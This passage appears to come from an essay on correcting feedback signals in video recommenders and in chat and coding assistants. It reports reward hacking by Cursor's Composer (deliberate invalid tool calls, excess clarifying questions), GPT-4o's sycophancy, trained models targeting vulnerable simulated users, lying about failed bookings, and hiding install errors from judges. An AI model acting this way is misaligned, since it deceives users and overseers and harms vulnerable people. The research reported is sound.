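The third step lets a few thousand answers a day influence the ranking of every video. The main model has already learned from a vast number of views who tends to watch and like what, so the small model only has to learn how those predictions relate to people's interests. For example, it might learn that a long predicted watch time is weaker evidence of interest when the user is unlikely to share the video.

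Meta also uses the survey model earlier, when choosing candidate videos. A video that is not chosen never reaches the final formula, so changing the formula cannot promote it.

The table compares the survey model with the rules that Meta had previously used to guess people's interests.

| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the videos picked as interesting that users agreed were interesting | 48.3% | 63.2% |
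| Recall: share of the interesting videos that the system picked | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched people's interests. A rule that labeled every video uninteresting would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The survey model is clearly better than that, but more than a third of the videos it picks still don't match people's interests.

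In a live test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta's announcement gives no margins of error. The model learned to predict answers to the same kind of survey question, so the ratings confirm that the correction works as designed but not that Meta asked the right question.

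This system adjusts a ranking score with learned feedback, much as a correction term adjusts a reward, but it is not the full RLHF procedure. People rate single videos instead of comparing behaviours, and Meta describes no policy trained with reinforcement learning to maximise the corrected score. That probably lowers the risk of over-optimisation, since no policy is being optimised to find videos that the survey model scores too highly. Creators might still produce such videos by making more of whatever the feed promotes.

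TikTok has a similar system. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys, one on whether people liked a video and the other on whether it is suitable for the platform. A model predicts the answers, and the ranking formula adds a weighted sum of these predictions to its other scores. After the launch, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

### Asking whether people will return

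Another Meta survey asks people how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared this question with two others across 18 countries. They first trained a model to predict from behaviour whether someone would come back the next day, then added each survey's answers to the model in turn.

| Survey added | Answers collected | Accuracy of the prediction |
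|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Likelihood of returning | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the person's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Match with the person's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning significantly improved the prediction. The interest question did not, even though it has the same wording as the Reels survey, and Meta reports that the Reels correction raised retention, meaning that more people kept coming back. Both findings can be true, because one answer may be of little use in predicting whether that person opens the app tomorrow, even if better-matched videos bring people back.

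The three questions overlap but are not interchangeable. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers about interests. Answers about returning were closer to those about time well spent for learning and do-it-yourself videos, but closer to those about interests for celebrity and fashion videos. So the choice of question probably affects which kinds of video rank higher in the feed.

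A small model predicts the probability p that a user would call a return likely, and the ranking changes as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, the score stays the same.

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.5. A celebrity clip with a score of 1.00 and a p of 0.18 drops to 0.90. A woodworking lesson with a score of 0.85 and a p of 0.80 rises to 0.95 and now ranks above the clip. As with the bounded corrections for robots, a wrong prediction can do only limited damage, because no video can gain more than α or lose more than 0.38 × β.

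In a 14-day live test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026%. Reported content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a test this short does not show whether users benefit in the longer run.

### Satisfaction as a reinforcement learning reward

Google has added survey answers to the reward of a system that does use reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021) first presented the method, and the 2025 paper by Christakopoulou and colleagues describes the same system. REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow it. It can therefore credit a video for what the user does later in the visit, which Meta's and TikTok's ranking formulas do not count.

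The policy shares most of its network with a second output that predicts whether the user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5. The reward is

reward = engagement × predicted probability of satisfaction

with one exception: if the probability is below 0.75, the reward is zero. Suppose someone watches a misleading video for ten minutes, with a predicted satisfaction of 0.6, and a useful one for five minutes, with 0.9. Without the cut-off, the rewards would be 6 and 4.5, and the policy would learn to prefer the misleading video. With it, they are 0 and 4.5. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Adding the cut-off achieved both.

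Most survey answers were favourable, so a predictor trained without correction could have predicted that everyone would like everything. The researchers gave unfavourable answers three to five times the weight in training, then adjusted the predictions back to realistic levels. They also trained the policy on engagement alone until the predictor was reliable enough to use.

The live test lasted over a month and compared this policy with one that learned only from engagement. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23%, and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. A separate model estimated both figures because so few people answer surveys. In the actual survey answers, five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Users also dismissed 3.03% fewer items, which is the best evidence because the satisfaction predictor never learned from dismissals. These effects are small,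 perhaps partly because the policy only nominated candidates, which another model then ranked.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) follow the RLHF procedure more closely in *PrefRec*. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to 20,000 pairs of viewing histories from a short-video platform and trained a policy on its scores. Although the paper's title refers to human preferences, a script chose between the histories in every pair. It selected those in which people watched more per visit or came back sooner than was usual for them.

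On records from users kept out of training, the policy beat the best of seven alternatives by 21% on visit length, 55% on visit frequency and 30% on a mixture of the two. The test scored each policy by how likely it was to repeat the recommendations from sessions that had gone well, and no user saw the policy's own choices. It also measured success by the same kind of engagement that the script was written to favor. PrefRec may be a good way to turn long-term engagement into a reward, but it does not test whether engagement is the right goal.

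*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The system asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. The system trains a separate set of parameters on these answers so that the far more numerous clicks do not outweigh them.

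Kuaishou then applies a version of DPO. A feed that learns continuously has no natural fixed reference policy, so the part of the network that learns from the questionnaire serves as the reference. Li and colleagues report that satisfaction improved consistently in live tests, and the system is now in regular use.

Two systems rely on users' behaviour instead. *RecoMind* (2025) aims to improve satisfaction within a visit, but its reward is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, such as whether the user watches a video. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a reward model with direct feedback from users' behaviour, adjusted for video length, partly because the reward model was open to reward hacking. Time spent in the app rose by 0.269% with the reward model and 0.299% with direct feedback. Direct feedback removes one proxy that a policy could exploit, but time in the app still measures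 engagement, so the test does not show which version satisfied people more.

### People who do not answer

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse et al., 2020) reported that only about 2% of people answered Google's satisfaction survey, and that items with higher ratings also had higher response rates. Because satisfied people are more likely to answer, a model trained on the raw answers would overestimate how satisfied everyone else is.

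The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting. A second model predicts each person's chance of answering, and training weights each answer by the inverse of that chance. Suppose 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional users see a survey. Of the frequent users, 4% answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the occasional users, 1% answer, and 50% of those are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 74%, because 40 of the 50 answers come from frequent users. Giving each occasional user's answer four times the weight lowers the estimate to 65%.

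In Google's live test, this correction reduced unsatisfying engagement overall, especially among people who rarely answered surveys. Unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among those who answered most often, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for serving the others better.

But weighting can use only what the company knows about the user, the item and the circumstances, so if two apparently similar people see the same video and only the satisfied one replies, no weight can recover the other's opinion. Answers from people who rarely reply also get large weights, which makes the estimates noisy. Google's researchers capped the weights to limit the noise and accepted some remaining bias.

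A survey's timing can also leave people out. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so anyone who skips the video sooner never sees the question. The Meta survey about returning also covered skipped videos. But no survey inside a feed reaches people who have stopped using the app, and they may have had the strongest objections to it.

### What happens when a feed follows stated preferences

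Even if everyone answered, a feed that gave people what they asked for might not serve everyone it affects. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then judged the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

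The tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the most recent tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and they lowered readers' opinion of that side. Readers liked the ranking's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18, so the ranking was promoting political content that they did not particularly want.

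The researchers then built a third feed for each reader from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the reader most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-ranked feed. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

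This feed reflected what its readers said they wanted, but the targets of the remaining attacks had no say in it. Many tweets had equal ratings, and when the researchers broke those ties in favour of tweets without hostility, attacks became much rarer and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. This variant depends on a judgement about what is good for society, which a survey of individual users does not provide.

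The third feed was part of an exploratory analysis, and nobody used it. About half of its small pool of tweets came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might get a better result, or it might find even more posts that agree with the reader.

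### When retention decides what a company keeps

Meta reports that every use of its interest model improved its most important measures of retention. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues cite a strong correlation between favourable survey answers and the number of daily users. A sensible argument for such tests is that people tend to return to things they value, and a misleading title that wins a click today may make a visit next week less likely. If the operational goal is the company's growth, retention is close to that goal.

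Retention is another proxy for how well a feed serves its users. People also return out of habit, and a feed may raise retention by changing what they want. Surveys that ask users whether they expect to return have the same problem, because a person can honestly expect to come back to videos they would rather give up. Time spent in the app can also mislead, since someone who quickly finds out how to fix a tap and leaves may be more satisfied than someone who stays for an hour.

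Choosing corrections by their effect on retention also distorts the evidence. Suppose a company tests 20 corrections that all raise satisfaction, but ten raise retention and ten lower it. If it launches and publishes only the ten that raise retention, satisfaction and retention will always appear to rise together, even though they conflicted in half of the tests. Bakhshi and colleagues argue that their results show how listening to users can resolve the trade-off between growth and responsibility. That conclusion would be more convincing if companies also published the corrections they rejected.

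A company could reduce the problem by deciding before a test how much retention it would give up for a given rise in satisfaction. It could then survey the same people months later, including those who had left.

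## Corrections in chat and coding assistants

RLHF became widely known for correcting a mismatch between what language models learn and what people use them for. A language model first learns to predict the next word of internet text. Exam questions on web pages often appear in lists, so a model with only this training may respond to a question by writing more questions.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues called next-word prediction a misaligned objective and corrected it at OpenAI with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote sample answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons from 33,000 requests in the usual RLHF procedure, including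 a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

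People who had supplied none of the training comparisons liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. Still, Ouyang and colleagues describe it as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors also had to guess what the writer of each request wanted. A company whose product is already in use can learn from the writer's own reaction instead.

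### Rewards from programmers' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI model, Composer, that can read files, run commands and change code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains it on what users do. Most training for models like Composer takes place in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer closely, but not the person who directs the work, so Cursor adds a second kind of training:

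1. Users work with the current version of Composer, which produces billions of tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Cursor's software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. The company runs the new version through a set of coding tests to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users and the cycle repeats.

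A cycle takes about five hours, so users are reacting to the version in training or one very close to it. Feedback on older versions would make over-optimisation more likely. The rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of them.

In a live comparison, edits by Cursor's improved Composer 1.5 stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures. The shorter delays may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

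Users usually react within an hour of an edit, which is too soon for many faults in the code to show. If someone finds a bug a week later, Cursor could have released more than 30 newer versions by then. The company expects future versions to work alone for hours at a time. Feedback would then be rarer, but clearer because users would be judging finished work.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

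Composer learned to exploit two faults in how Cursor calculated rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a real attempt averages −0.6, while a broken call has no effect on training. Training therefore shifts Composer from real attempts toward broken calls. On a task that Composer completes 90% of the time, a real attempt averages +0.8, so Composer keeps trying. The broken calls would be concentrated in hard tasks, where people expect some failures anyway.

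Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data and giving them a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they first noticed the problem.

The second fault involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to avoid penalties by asking a question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however seldom Composer edited anything. Cursor's monitoring showed the editing rate dropping, and engineers changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

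In both cases, avoiding the task earned more reward than attempting it, as it does for a self-driving car that stays parked because crashes are heavily penalized. Avoidance can even raise the share of edits that users keep. For example, Composer might receive 60 easy requests, where users would keep 95% of its edits, and 40 risky ones, where they would keep half. If it makes an edit for all 100 requests, users keep 77. If it edits only for the easy ones, users keep 57 of 60, so the share rises from 77% to 95% even though users get 20 fewer useful edits. A company that tracks how often users keep edits therefore also needs to track how often the model makes them.

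Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use than in a simulator, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails. That is true of many faults, but these two came from how the company handled the feedback, and collecting more reactions under the same rules would only have reinforced them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had trouble with a simpler reaction, the thumbs-up. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

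OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes they together weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

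A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight approval gets:

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 0.2 to the weight on approval, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. A team that tested the changes separately would miss the problem. OpenAI has not published its real weights and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs-up reward is a likely but unproven contributor to the flattery.

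OpenAI's tests before release missed the change for different reasons. Its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests include thumbs-up ratings, however, so the company was partly checking the model against a signal it had trained on. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

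By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour or personality problems could now block a release even when its metrics looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

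In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change could help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later find hollow. But it requires a good measure of long-term satisfaction, which recommendation companies have struggled to find.

### Training on the approval of vulnerable users

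Six months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when approval is the only reward. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and used other language models to play the users and rate its responses.

In each round, the program selected the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and the lowest-rated sixteenth. Training made the responses in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a good or bad label for each response, so it suits thumbs-up data, which contains no pairs to compare. The researchers repeated this in four settings:

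| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The experience that followed a harmful choice | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

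The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Each conversation began with notes on the user's character, and only users whose notes suggested they were gullible or dependent rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage harm in their conversations and to behave well in the rest.

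A model can gain approval by giving harmful encouragement only to the users who approve of it. Suppose 20 users in every 1,000 approve only of harmful encouragement, and the other 980 approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 980 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets all 1,000. Average approval would therefore go up in a live test, and most users would see nothing wrong.

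Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often changed little after this training, and they did not change when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but began subtly discouraging people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

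All the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward harm. The researchers acknowledge that the setting with risky actions is unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but does not estimate how many people would give it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, though even these are small by 2026 standards.

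Paid judges are a safer source of feedback than users in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the particular judge who will rate it and so can exploit only weaknesses that judges share. When a company trains on its users' ratings, Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious responses from the training conversations, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the exploitative behaviour.

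### How much current models flatter

Measurements from 2026 find flattery in every model tested, but how much depends on the definition. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, count only praise beyond what the situation deserves:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted

If the result is negative, it counts as zero. How much praise is warranted depends on the quality of the user's contribution and the user's likely ability. Warm congratulations for simple arithmetic suit a five-year-old but would be excessive for an engineer.

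By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.4 and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied far more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of chemistry answers and 41.9% of answers about moral problems, and GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of the moral answers. A chemistry answer is right or wrong, which leaves less room for flattery. The exact percentages depend on a fairly subjective threshold, since two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately about which praise was excessive, and agreed less with the researchers than with each other.

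Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged and kept its praise in proportion. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). It used the findings in training two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

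In the broadest comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. On average, every model flattered the user and gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024, so whatever companies changed after the GPT-4o episode has not visibly reduced this kind of sycophancy across the market.

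They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and donations, with or without advice from a chatbot. The advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because even sycophantic advice contained useful information. Most of the experts they surveyed had expected it to push the two groups further apart. A more flattering version of the chatbot brought the groups together less, and people found it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

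That last result conflicts with the idea that users always reward more flattery. But facts can help with many of these decisions, and people were less interested in consulting the chatbot about moral ones. The other two studies found the most flattery in moral and personal conversations, where users may well reward it more with a thumbs-up. Even if the average user dislikes extra flattery, a model could learn to flatter the minority who enjoy it, as models did in the experiments with simulated users.

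### Combining preferences with automatic checks

When a program can check part of an answer, developers can rely less on human approval. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run new code against a set of tests. Developers then use human preferences for what the program cannot judge, such as whether an explanation is clear. Cursor separates the two by stage, training mostly in simulated environments and adding to that with users' reactions. OpenAI combines different rewards in the same training run and sets their relative weights.

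When a reward is a weighted sum of test results and preference, a high preference score can make up for failed tests. Suppose one piece of code fails its tests but reads well, so it scores 0 on the tests and 0.9 on preference. Another works but is clumsy, so it scores 1 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.3 on the tests and 0.7 on preference, the broken code gets the higher reward, 0.63 to 0.51.

Multiplying the two scores avoids this. The broken code then gets 0 and the working code 0.3, so preferences only affect the ranking of code that works. Google's recommender likewise multiplies engagement by predicted satisfaction.

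With multiplication, a solution that fails the tests earns nothing, however much people liked it. This is a problem when the tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real software projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. A correct solution that takes another approach may fail, and training would then steer the model away from it.

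### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

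Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not fix the original problem. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and they approved only 68% of the human changes that the same projects had accepted in the past. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' success rate was still 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests.

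The models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after criticism. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Dang, Goh and colleagues tested newer models by a different method in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026). They collected 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 projects and wrote a small program to check each rule. Four models then worked on 500 tasks. The table shows the results when the models ran in OpenHands, software that lets a language model edit files and run commands.

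| Model | Tasks solved, according to the tests | Applicable rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.6% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.4% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.4% | 63.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.2% | 57.2% |

Many of the rules are minor. One project limits the first line of a change description to 71 characters, though a maintainer might well accept a longer one. But the rules also differ between projects, so a model cannot learn one set of habits that suits them all. The widely used web framework Django requires an issue number in each change description, while Flask, a similar framework, forbids it.

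The researchers told the models where to find the rules and asked them to look, but the models searched for them in only 28.9% of runs. When the researchers supplied the rules in a single file, compliance rose by an average of 8.75 percentage points, but many violations remained, so ignorance of the rules was only part of the problem.

Because a program checks each rule, developers could add these checks to the training reward without collecting more human judgements. Human reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of the checks, and developers would first need to correct the faulty ones because a model could learn to exploit them during training. People would still have to judge matters that no rule covers, such as whether a change is needlessly complicated.

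Projects often accept code with little judgement, so acceptance can be an unreliable reward for a model. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes in which AI agents had tried to make software run faster. Projects accepted 57% of them. In 81% of the accepted changes by OpenAI's Codex and 95% of those by Cursor, the person who approved the change had also set the agent to work. That person usually approved it within minutes and left no review. When the researchers ran a set of rejected changes themselves, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. For changes like these, timing the code before and after would be a more reliable reward than acceptance.

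## What preference feedback cannot tell a system

Collecting more judgements of the same kind reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it does not solve other problems. People judge only what they see, they want different things, their answers fit more than one reward, and a system can change what they want.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better technique within RLHF can solve, and fundamental ones, which need a different method or extra safeguards. The paper describes the boundary between the two as soft and several of the cases as marginal.

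| Problem | Class in 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judges do not see everything | Tractable | Teams can show them whatever the system observes |
| Judges can be misled | Fundamental | People make mistakes, and training exploits them |
| One reward cannot represent people who disagree | Fundamental | Any method of aligning AI has this problem |
| A reward model can go wrong even if every answer was right | Fundamental, but marginal | A finite sample never covers every situation |
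| One person's values are hard to write as a reward | Fundamental, but marginal | Values depend on context and change over time |

Later research has made some of these problems look easier and others harder.

### What the judge does not see

Suppose an AI assistant installs software, and the judge sees only the computer's log. The assistant can add a short instruction that hides error messages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to explain how the judge's honest answers can teach a system to conceal its failures.

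Suppose an installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, not trying is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't find out that anything is wrong. When the log has no record of the installation, the judge has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

| Behaviour | True average return | As seen by a judge who thinks silence means failure 10% of the time | As seen by a judge who thinks so 90% of the time |
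|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Do not install | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

Training on the trusting judge's comparisons leads the assistant to hide errors, and collecting more comparisons only makes this more reliable. In simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant's behaviour switched at exactly the level of judge suspicion they had calculated.

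A suspicious judge can also teach an assistant the wrong behavior. For example, some software prints nothing when it installs correctly. If the judge takes that silence as a bad sign, the assistant learns to print a long log that the user does not want. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and they use "deceptive inflation" for making results look better than they are. They proved that a policy must do at least one of the two if it looks best to the judge but is not the best. The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the judge.

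Casper and colleagues suggest showing judges more information, which works when the problem is a badly placed camera but less well when the missing information is one line in a log of thousands of lines.

Another remedy is to model what the judge believes. The reward model then treats each of the judge's answers as a comparison of two guesses about what happened, and infers the true returns from these comparisons. The answers may still not determine those returns. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward that overvalues one case and undervalues the other, so that the average stays the same, fits every answer the judge could give.

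In four toy cases with a simulated judge, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the judge's answers would leave the reward ambiguous. The method also requires knowing what the judge believes, which will differ from person to person. So when a team cannot show judges everything, the problem is harder to solve than it seemed in 2023. It may be easier to add a few full inspections to the many partial ones.

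### What the judge cannot work out

Judges can also make mistakes when they have all the information. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time to check summaries written by a language model missed more than half of the critical errors. Training on such judgements could favour the errors people overlook.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens in practice. People judged a language model's answers before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten for each program. The model hardly became more accurate, but the judges made more mistakes:

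| Task and training reward | Judges' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They checked only one of the experiments, which did not support the original claims once corrected, and they acknowledge in a longer version of the critique that their evidence is not comprehensive. The argument that training can exploit judges' mistakes still holds, but the original study doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF does this.

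The usual response is to give judges an AI assistant that points out errors, writes tests or argues the other side. With this help, a person might find a bug in ten minutes instead of an hour. But somebody then has to check the assistant, and Casper and colleagues see no way to avoid this regress completely. In three sets of experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Those figures date from 2023. Today's far more capable models should find more errors, but they could also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

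### When people want different things

Suppose 60 people prefer A to B by 1 unit of benefit, 40 prefer B to A by 10 units, and everyone always picks the option they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model scores A higher, even though B provides 3.4 units more benefit on average. Asking a million people would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the reward model would still score A higher.

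The same thing can happen with one judge. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is always worth 1. Another is worth 10, but the judge recognises its value only 40% of the time and otherwise sees it as worthless. The second kind loses most comparisons, although it is worth more on average.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for missing information that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or what instructions they followed. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, which slightly improves the service for most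 students but badly harms those who need the money.

With unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. This rule can give odd results. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins the Borda count, even though a majority ranks blue first.

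| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although most people put blue first. Green is nobody's favourite, but without it blue would beat red by three to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner. A team could do this by accident if its comparison set contained many similar clips.

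Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would get four wins, green five and blue six.

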